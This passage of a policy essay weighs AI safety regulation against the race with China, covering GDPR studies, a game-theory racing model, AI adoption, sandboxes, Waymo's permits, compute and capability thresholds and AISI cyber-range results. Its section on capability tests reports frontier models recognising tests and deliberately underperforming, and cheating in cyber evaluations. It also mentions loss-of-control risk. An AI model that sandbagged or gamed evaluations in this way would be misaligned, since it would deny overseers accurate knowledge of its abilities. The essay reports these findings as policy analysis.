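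Investment fell as well. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jia, Jin and Wagman compared young technology companies in the European Union with similar ones in the United States, before and after the law took effect. Relative to the American companies, the European ones made 17.6 percent fewer deals with investors per week, and the average deal was 39.6 percent smaller. The study covered only the first months under the law, so some investors may have delayed investing rather than decided against it.

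Both studies have a credible design, but the harm they found was mainly that small companies gave up or never started. An app maker with three employees has to pay for the same legal advice as a much larger one. Frontier laws such as SB 53 mostly don't apply to such companies, and the large developers they cover spend so much on data centres that the cost of a compliance department is small by comparison. The privacy law also restricted personal data that many apps needed for their business, whereas a duty to test a model or report an accident doesn't restrict anything a developer needs for training.

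The studies would be a better guide to a law that covered every company building products on top of frontier models, or one with a threshold low enough to include start-ups. They also suggest that investors react to the prospect of regulation, which could affect small AI developers that hope to grow past the threshold.

Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who accepts that the privacy law has compliance costs, especially for small companies, but blames Europe's technology gap with America mostly on fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. This is compatible with the two studies, because a law can reduce the number of apps by a third without being the reason Europe has no company like Google.

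Supporters of regulation rely on the Porter hypothesis, which the business scholar Michael Porter developed with Claas van der Linde in the 1990s. They argued that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find better ways of working, and that the savings can cover some or all of the cost of compliance. Their modest claim is that rules prompt innovation, and their bolder claim is that this innovation leaves companies better off than they would have been without the rules.

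There is good evidence for the modest claim that regulation can prompt companies to innovate. Calel and Dechezleprêtre, in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016), studied the European carbon market, which makes large factories and power stations pay for their emissions. Small plants were exempt, so the researchers could compare companies in the scheme with similar companies outside it. The scheme raised patenting of low-carbon technology by as much as 10 percent among the companies it covered, without reducing their patenting in other fields.

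The bold claim has weaker support, and Abiri overstates it. Abiri writes that a meta-analysis by Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb confirms that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation", but the most common result in the research they pooled was no statistically significant effect on competitiveness. That result contradicts the idea that strict rules ruin an industry, but it does not show that the rules pay for themselves.

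For frontier AI, the modest claim probably means that safety rules would lead to more safety research, just as a carbon price leads to low-carbon patents. Better tests or stronger protection against hackers would be valuable, but they would not by themselves make a model more capable, which is what countries are competing on. Timing is also a problem, because innovations that offset the cost of an environmental rule can take years to arrive, and a lead in AI is a matter of months.

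Some of Abiri's other examples compare good regulation with bad regulation, rather than with no regulation. The median time the US drug regulator took to review a new medicine fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and let the agency charge companies fees. This shows that a regulator with money and deadlines works faster, but not that companies would have been slower without a regulator. Britain's "regulatory sandbox" lets financial companies try out products under supervision, and companies that took part raised 15 percent more funding. But a sandbox mostly helps companies cope with rules that already exist. Abiri also presents, alongside evidence on AI, a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth, but that survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency.

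Abiri also gives an opposite example, the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened the supervision of American banks after the financial crisis. It raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share. Abiri concludes that the design of a rule matters more than whether a rule exists. The evidence supports that conclusion better than it supports the claim that the trade-off is an illusion.

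Since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer generative AI to the public, which bears on Sacks's claim that it would never accept limits. Abiri reports that this process made the search company Baidu hold back its chatbot for about six months, twice as long as the entire American lead. Later models passed in weeks, once companies knew which documents to prepare. But China's leaders also feel the pressure of the race, and they dropped a plan for blanket licensing from the final rules. The remaining rules deal largely with political content, so an American rule against catastrophic risk might not have a Chinese counterpart.

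The most direct evidence so far is limited, but it suggests that a country can keep its lead under light rules. SB 53 has applied to the big Californian developers since January 2026, and American companies still had the best models in December. Nobody knows how far ahead they would have been without the law, but if such duties were as damaging as their opponents feared, the American lead should have shrunk more than it did.

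### Whether being ahead makes a country safer

Even a lasting lead in AI would be worth little if a country had to make itself vulnerable to keep it. Abiri's main argument is that keeping a lead does require a country to make itself vulnerable. The argument covers three periods, which correspond to those in Amodei's testimony.

Abiri's main near-term concern is disinformation, with a briefer discussion of cyberattacks. Cheap models let a small group produce fake news, videos and voices on a scale that used to require an intelligence service. Proposed remedies include labeling images with their origin, requiring social media platforms to disclose how they rank posts, and holding platforms liable if they ignore obvious abuse. All of these need a law or an international agreement.

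Within a few years, models may help many more people make biological weapons. Governments would then want developers to test models before release and suppliers to screen DNA orders. Abiri pays particular attention to open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

In the long term, companies may build systems that match or exceed human abilities and then lose control of them. Abiri argues that a race makes this more likely because each side cuts corners out of fear that the other is about to succeed. Abiri also argues that no one could recall or repair such a system once control was lost.

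Supporters of the race can accept much of this. Many of the near-term remedies apply to platforms, and DNA screening applies to suppliers, so a government could adopt both and still have a fast-moving AI industry. Rules on American developers may slow the industry, and they would not stop a criminal from running a Chinese model. If a disaster with a very advanced system would be irreversible, that would be true whichever country's developer caused it. The long-term danger is a reason to want every developer to be careful, but it does not settle what one country should do when others refuse.

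Abiri's case is strongest on theft. If a country leads in AI but protects its models poorly, rivals can steal them and catch up. Abiri mentions the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model, which led to many modified versions, and a breach at OpenAI the same year that exposed details of its work. A rule that makes developers guard their model weights slows them down a little but protects the lead, so the wish to stay ahead is a reason for some binding duties. Biden's order asked companies to report on how they protect their weights.

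A lead can also make a country safer if the country uses the time to improve its defences. Anthropic gave Mythos a restricted release in April 2026, when open-weight models were about half a year behind it in hacking. This let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws before everyone had a similar tool. Such a head start is temporary. By November, according to Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 had hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying repairs that had not yet reached users. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone on the first day, defenders would have had no head start, even though America's lead would have been the same.

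The security value of a lead in AI depends on how much of it a country uses to take precautions. The best argument for speed is that a country needs a lead before it can use one this way. But a lead adds little safety if the country never uses it for precautions.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple game-theory model of this problem. The two-developer version is enough to show how it works.

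Each developer has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so any increase in safety reduces its progress by the same amount. The developer with the higher score wins and builds the powerful system. The winner's safety level is the probability that the system does not cause a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.3, for example, has a 70 percent chance of causing one.

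A developer values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A developer does not mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose that both sides know the leader's advantage in capability, Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. The rival then wins, and has a chance of about *s* − Δ of avoiding disaster. If it stays behind, the value of the outcome to it is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is the better choice when

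*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without giving its rival a reason to cut corners and pass it. This limit rises with the size of the lead and falls with enmity.

If the lead is 0.2, enmity is 1, and the leader wins ties, a leader facing no rule chooses a safety level of 0.2. It wins, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

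If a rule requires both developers to maintain a safety level of at least 0.6, the rival can no longer go below that, so the leader can go up to 0.8 and still match the rival's score. The leader wins as before, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. The leader ends up safer than the rule requires because the rule limits how far its rival can cut safety.

If the same rule binds only the leader, the rival can win. At a safety level of 0.6, the leader gives up three times its advantage, so the rival can win with any level below 0.4. The rival will choose a level as close to 0.4 as it can, because it does not want a disaster either. The chance of disaster is then about 60 percent.

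| Rule | Leader's safety | Rival's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.2 | 0 | Leader | 80% |
| At least 0.6 for both | 0.8 | 0.6 | Leader | 20% |
| At least 0.6 for the leader only | 0.6 | Just under 0.4 | Rival | About 60% |

The last case partly supports both sides of the debate. Vance and Sacks are right that a strict rule on one country's developers can let the other country win. That is also the worst of the three outcomes by the leader's own values, since with enmity of 1 it gains nothing from a rival's safe victory. Supporters of regulation are right that the world is less likely to suffer a disaster than with no rule, because the slower leader puts less pressure on its rival, which can then take some safety precautions of its own.

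That second result depends on the size of the lead, though. With a lead of 0.4 instead of 0.2, an unregulated leader would choose a safety level of 0.4. A rule requiring 0.6 from the leader alone would let the rival win with a level just under 0.2, raising the chance of disaster from 60 percent to about 80. So a country that is far ahead can lose more by regulating alone than one that is barely ahead, if its rule requires more safety than it can provide and still win.

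The paper also found that danger increases when developers know more about each other's capabilities and their own. This suggests that openness does not always help, though the finding concerns knowledge of a rival's capabilities, not the publication of safety plans.

All these numbers depend on the assumption, which Abiri disputes, that each unit of safety reduces progress by a full unit. If it reduced progress by only a quarter of a unit, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 could choose a safety level of 0.8 without falling behind, even with no rule on its rival. Developers in the model would choose that level without a rule, because they count a disaster as a total loss. Real companies may choose less safety, because their shareholders can lose no more than they invested and the public bears the rest of the damage. A rule could then make a company safer without making it lose the race.

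The model's players are also developers, not countries. This distinction matters in 2026 because the nearest rival of each leading American company is another American company, and a federal rule would bind both. According to Mantell and Stewart, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October, with Google close behind.

Suppose a third developer joins the example, so that the American leader is 0.05 ahead of a second American company and 0.2 ahead of a Chinese one, with enmity of 1 between all three. Without a rule, competition at home pushes the leader's safety down to 0.05, and the chance of disaster is 95 percent. If a federal rule requires safety of 0.2 from both American companies, the chance of disaster falls to 80 percent, and the leader still beats the Chinese developer even if that developer takes no precautions. A stricter rule would put the lead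 at risk unless China adopted one too, or unless precautions slowed developers less than the model assumes.

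## How rules speed up or slow down adoption

The race with China is about who builds the best models, but most of the economic benefit governments expect from AI comes from its adoption by firms, public bodies and individuals. A rule can affect adoption without affecting frontier development, or the reverse. California's SB 53 places duties on a few companies that train very large models, but none on a hospital that pays to use one. The state's permits for driverless taxis bind the taxi company, not frontier developers.

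A rule on frontier AI affects users if it takes a model away from them, as the export controls on Mythos and Fable did for non-citizens. A short delay would matter less, because about three quarters of American businesses don't use AI at all, and few of them are likely to be waiting for a model that is one month newer.

### Who uses AI

Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 percent of American businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a federal statistics office, puts the share at just over 21 percent in the second quarter, according to TechInformed. Fortune reported that the share had reached a quarter of businesses by December.

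Large firms use AI more than small ones. About 37 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI in the spring, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32 percent when firms were weighted by their number of employees. When Gallup surveyed workers in the third quarter, 53 percent said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent said they used it daily (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026). The 53 percent figure is so high partly because it includes people who rarely use AI.

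Older Census figures are not comparable with these, because the bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and since November 2025 has asked about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the old question, about 9 percent of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and adoption at the end of June was in line with that. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in January, so the repeal did not lift adoption noticeably above what firms had planned. This is unsurprising, since the order's compulsory duty fell on developers.

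### What holds firms back

In its Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA, the White House said that slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, limited AI more than the supply of models did. For sectors such as healthcare, it blamed distrust or poor understanding of the technology, complex regulation, and a lack of clear standards for governance and for reducing risk. Repealing rules helps only with the complexity, and someone would still have to write the missing standards.

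The remark that large organisations are slow to adopt AI may still be right, even though the Census figures show that they are the firms most likely to use it. A bank that uses AI in one department counts as a user, but may be slow to adopt it everywhere else.

In a 2024 Census study, *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, Bonney and colleagues found that the most common reason firms gave for not using AI was that it did not apply to their business. Models have become far more capable since then, and some of those firms have presumably changed their minds.

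Companies that see no profit in an AI tool will also hold back, whatever the law requires. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies that reported any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. The Bureau of Economic Analysis found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

### Whether safeguards raise trust

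Distrust is the obstacle to adoption that safety rules might plausibly reduce. Polling shows that 91 percent of Americans want guardrails, but not whether they would use AI more if they got them. Experiments come closer to answering that question.

Scharowski and colleagues, in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), asked 302 people about AI systems with and without a label showing that an auditor had approved them. The label raised trust and willingness to use the systems, and the effect was larger where the stakes were high. Giving people some control over the output also seems to help. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were more willing to rely on an imperfect forecasting program if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

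Transparency was less effective. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Participants who could see how a simple model worked predicted its output better, but they did not follow its advice any more closely and were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

These experiments concern safeguards that users can see. Someone choosing software for an office wouldn't see that a frontier developer has to report its training runs, so that requirement is unlikely to raise sales. More trust is also an improvement only if the product deserves it, because a label on a bad system would increase both use and harm.

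### Sandboxes

The Action Plan proposed regulatory sandboxes, temporary trials under relaxed or closely supervised rules, for researchers and companies willing to share their data and results. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration would support them. In September 2025 Senator Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, a 41-page bill that Hendrix and Lennett (2025), in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*, describe as a way for AI developers to apply for waivers from federal regulations. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2750*, an application would go through these steps:

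1. The company applies to waive or modify a particular rule, and the agency responsible for that rule has 90 days to decide. It may ask for one extension of 30 days.
2. If the agency recommends changes to reduce a risk, the company has 60 days to revise its application, and the agency then has up to 60 more to decide.
3. If the agency misses its deadline, the director of the White House science office must presume that it has no objection.
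4. A waiver lasts two years. The company can renew it four times, for a total of ten years.

The SANDBOX Act's deadlines would protect companies from agencies that delay decisions on their applications. They would also let a risky waiver through when an office lacked the staff to review it in time, and ten years is a long time for an experiment. Congress had not passed the bill by February 2026, the date of the copy used for AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025).

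The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* cites as its main precedents Utah, which opened a sandbox for all industries in 2021, and the more than fifty countries that have used sandboxes for financial services. The Institute for Law & AI sees a further benefit in the Action Plan's version because regulators learn how to oversee a product by watching it in use. An agency that let its deadline pass would learn much less.

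While Cruz's bill would suspend rules, the European Union's AI Act takes a more cautious approach and uses sandboxes to help companies meet them. A company in a sandbox develops and tests its system under a plan agreed with a national authority. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it faces no fines for breaching the Act, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. At the end, it receives a report that it can use as evidence of compliance.

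Regulatory sandboxes and waivers are mostly tools for adoption. The federal rules that slow a company's use of AI are usually those of its sector, such as medicine or finance, and waiving them does not make a frontier model more or less dangerous. Frontier developers currently have no federal safety duties to waive. If Congress creates some, it will have to decide whether a sandbox can suspend them.

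### Standards that help a cautious buyer

Suppose a hospital is considering a program that looks for tumours in scans. The seller advertises high accuracy, but measured it on scans it chose itself. The hospital could run its own trial, which takes money and specialists, or it could wait, and no one will blame it for the consequences.

A standard speeds up the adoption of medical AI programs by replacing hundreds of separate trials with one set of tests. A body such as NIST first defines how to test the programs, on which kinds of patients, and which errors count. Sellers then have their products tested in the same way. A hospital can compare the results, buy the program that suits its patients, and point to the standard if someone later asks why it trusted the program. The Action Plan calls for work of this kind in healthcare, energy and agriculture. It also calls for NIST to measure how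 much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks, which would help firms that doubt the returns.

A standard can also slow a buyer down if the tests are expensive or lag behind the products. A hospital that relies on a test result may stop checking how the program performs on its own patients.

### Conditions on federal agencies' use

The Trump administration has used a third method in its own offices, encouraging AI use while attaching conditions to the risky cases. OMB, the budget office, paired its April 2025 memorandum on using AI with one on buying it, as DLA Piper's *White House releases guidance for AI acquisition and use in government* (2025) explains.

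The Executive Office of the President's memorandum on AI use strongly promotes rapid adoption. It gave large agencies 180 days to publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI. Every agency must name a chief AI officer to promote AI, and must share with other agencies the code it develops.

A use counts as high-impact only if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. For these uses an agency must:

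- test the system before deployment, in conditions close to real use;
- write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews and the official accepting the risk signs;
- monitor the system for faults and harm once it is running;
- train the people who operate it;
- keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal;
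- collect feedback from users and the public.

The memorandum exempts small, short pilots from its required practices if the chief AI officer approves the pilots. The same officer can waive a practice that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and the intelligence agencies do not have to apply any of the practices.

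Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring their high-impact AI tools into compliance with risk management rules or stop using them. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor reported full compliance for its one high-impact tool. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the inventory entries for 90 tools, including software that helps doctors review colonoscopies, and withdrew four others. NASA said its one high-impact tool had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security neither published an update nor replied.

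Other agencies reclassified tools. The Energy Department decided that two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant used at Oak Ridge National Laboratory were no longer high-impact, which exempted them from the practices. That may well be right for an office assistant. Some later changes at Homeland Security are harder to defend. The department published its inventory in July, three months late, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares it with the previous one. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted its entries on safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had moved a licence plate tool back to pilot status, although the department listed it as operational since September 2025.

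ICE also retired "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants with open cases were to abscond. ICE did not say why, so it is unclear whether the new conditions were the cause.

The weakness is that the agency that wants to use a tool also decides whether the tool is high-impact, and only OMB checks its decision. The conditions do not seem to have stopped adoption. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), found that agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, and OMB under Biden had introduced an earlier version of the conditions in March 2024. Use might have grown faster without them, but they were compatible with rapid growth.

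### Driverless cars in California

California lets companies put driverless cars on the road in stages. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing with nobody at the wheel, and a third for deployment, which allows public service. A separate commission decides whether the company may charge passengers. Since 2014, companies testing these cars have had to report any crash that causes injury or damage.

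Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has gone furthest. By November 2026 it operated in 15 American cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) and gave more than half a million rides a week. Its own safety analysis found that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, or 841 fewer in all (Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*).

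*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles. The study used crash reports from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicates and scrapes too minor for a human driver to report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

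The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the study. Driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. And Waymo did not drive on freeways during the study period, although freeways account for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The institute could not judge Waymo's competitors, because companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage. A reporting standard that included mileage would have let buyers and regulators compare the companies.

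In May 2026 Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones on freeways, and the DMV imposed restrictions and corrective measures, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), citing the federal recall notice, reports that at least eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November, but days later three cars drove into a coned-off stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

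On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after a series of incidents on Route 101, which Waymo said had caused no collisions or injuries. The restriction applies to both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit and lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets, its second such pause of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had freeway service, including Phoenix and Miami.

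On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

The permits probably delayed Waymo somewhat. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in a state without a comparable series of permits, and in San Francisco two years later. San Francisco is also a harder city to drive in, so the permits explain only part of the gap. Delay can also lead to more injuries. Waymo's figure of 841 avoided injury crashes over about 271 million miles works out to roughly three per million miles. If that figure is accurate, every million miles that a regulator postpones means about three more injury crashes, provided that human drivers cover the same distance instead.

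In return, the permits let the state act on a fault before a car killed a road worker. The permit process did not reveal the fault in advance, and the DMV learned of it only when cars drove past the cones marking road work. But the DMV could limit its response to freeways, leave the city service running, and require Waymo to prove that its next repair worked better than the last.

### Why the method suits cars better than models

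Waymo can change or ground all its cars, much as the developer of a closed model can change or withdraw it. Developers can't recall copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded, or a closed model that has been stolen. If California had found a fault in software that anyone could download and install, barring one company from the freeway would have done little.

Staged permission also needs a boundary between safer and riskier use. Regulators can set one for cars by limiting which roads they use, but a general-purpose model often uses the same skill to help one person repair a program and another break into it. A regulator would therefore have to limit who can use the model, roughly as Anthropic did with Mythos.

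Waymo's cars entered closed lanes at least eleven times in six weeks without a reported injury, and the DMV learned something from each incident. The institute's researchers could estimate a crash rate because they had dozens of minor crashes to count. Frontier safety laws, by contrast, address disasters that kill many people at once, and nobody can wait for several of those to happen before calculating a rate.

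The stages would also have to be short. Waymo opened in San Francisco two years after Phoenix, but open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones within months. By the time a long trial of a closed model ended, anyone might be able to download an equally capable open-weight model. A regulator could still widen access to a closed model one group of customers at a time, but it would have to base its first decision on tests of what the model can do, because there would be no record of use yet.

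## How safety duties can rise with what models can do

The main proposal for combining light regulation with protection is to leave most AI alone and place safety duties on developers whose models have dangerous abilities. A company that sells translation software would face no new duties, but a developer whose model can break into corporate networks would have to guard it more closely, limit who can use it or, in extreme cases, stop work on it.

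Leading developers already have voluntary plans of this kind. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe how a developer commits in advance to measures that take effect once a model crosses a capability threshold. In outline, the method has five steps:

1. Choose a harm, such as a criminal using a model to break into a company's network.
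2. Define a threshold, the level of ability at which that harm becomes much more likely, in terms that a tester can check.
3. Test the model, preferably with its safeguards off, since a thief or a skilled attacker may get round them.
4. Apply the safeguards that the plan sets for that level.
5. Retest when the model gets new training or tools, and at regular intervals.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the company's definition of "Critical", its top level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a broad goal supplied by a user.

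The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also asks them to define at least one tier of ability that no current model has reached, and to estimate when their own models will pass it. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI have published a voluntary framework with "yellow lines", which call for extra precautions, and "red lines", which can halt development or release.

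Safety duties that rise with what models can do keep costs low while models are weak, but only if the trigger for those duties reflects how dangerous a model is. Laws and company plans have used three triggers: the amount of computation used in training, the developer's size and the model's abilities.

### Compute thresholds

Engineers estimate the number of operations in a training run with a simple formula:

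operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so only these "active" parameters count. For a model with 10¹² (a trillion) active parameters and 2 × 10¹³ (20 trillion) training tokens, the estimate is

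6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is 20 percent above the common legal threshold of 10²⁶ and twelve times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. If the developer stopped training at 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁵ and California's law would not apply, although the model would probably be almost as capable.

A developer knows before training starts whether a model will cross a compute threshold, so the threshold can give a government early notice. It also exempts nearly everyone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the burden on industry is low because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

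According to *The Closing Window* (2026), compute thresholds work only if advanced models need large clusters of computers that a government can monitor, and if any model below the threshold is harmless. Developers could avoid needing large clusters by spreading a training run across many small ones. Governments could monitor smaller clusters too, but that would be more intrusive.

The second condition is already doubtful. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, which passes on much of the large model's ability for far less computation. Users can also get more out of a finished model by giving it more computation during inference, when it works on a problem. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends counting both training and inference computation, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing threshold counts training and none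 attaches a duty to inference. When AISI raised the limit on the computation that AI agents could use in its tests, the agents' measured abilities changed. A model that is harmless when run with little computation may therefore be dangerous when run with much more.

Fixed thresholds also catch more harmless models over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computation used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows 64-fold in three years, so a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover ordinary products. Regulators also have to trust the computation figures that developers report, because no government can check them independently.

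### Size thresholds

A revenue or cost threshold exempts companies from heavy duties they cannot afford. This addresses the main harm economists found in Europe's privacy law, that it drove out small firms. New York's law and a Massachusetts bill use the same $500 million revenue test as California, according to CSIS.

But a company's revenue shows whether it can pay for compliance, not how dangerous its model is. A start-up with rich investors and no sales would escape California's heavier duties however dangerous its model was, while a large company would face them even for a weak model that took enough computation to train. SB 1047 used training cost as well as computation to decide which models it covered. Governor Newsom vetoed it, warning that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

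Legislators have tried to close this gap. A Michigan bill covers any model that cost more than $5 million in computation, if the developer has spent $100 million on models in the past year. It seems aimed at cheap models from expensive research, like DeepSeek's R1. An early version of New York's law covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million, but legislators removed that provision. A developer could have avoided it anyway by making a small model without distillation.

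The EU AI Office's power to designate smaller models is more flexible. A draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general propose rules for smaller developers, but only the legislature could have put them into effect. That process would have been slower and more democratic than the EU's, but the final law left it out.

### Capability thresholds

Testing a model for the dangerous ability itself comes closest to measuring the harm, and the June 2026 executive order does this with its classified cyber threshold. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so the warning comes late.

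Tests can also miss abilities. A model that fails a test might have succeeded with more time, better tools or better instructions. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites evidence that frontier models can recognise some tests and deliberately do badly on them. Cheating causes the opposite error, because a model that finds a shortcut can score well without the skill the test was meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

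Even an accurate test can flag a model that does more good than harm, because defenders need the same skills as attackers. Crossing a capability threshold should therefore usually lead to limits on who can use the model rather than a ban.

The three triggers work better together. Regulators can easily use computation to determine which developers must test their models, then use the test results to determine which safeguards to require. They would still need a power like the AI Office's to cover small models that turn out to be dangerous.

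### How quickly cyber abilities have grown

The best public record of a dangerous ability comes from the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must attack on its own. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Mythos averaged 22 steps per attempt, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 percent of a separate set of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

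In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI then introduced "Zero Energy", a much harder range.

| Results published | Model | Range | Successful attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
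| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) planted a weak route in the earlier ranges for models to find. The new range had stronger security and no planted route (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run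 took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching it, and a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no passwords. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in. The test therefore shows that these models can take over a hardened network from a partial foothold if nobody intervenes, but not that someone with the public version could do the same to a company with alert defenders.

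The best model also fell short of the maximum on a second outside test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges in a set based on real software and hardware, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category.

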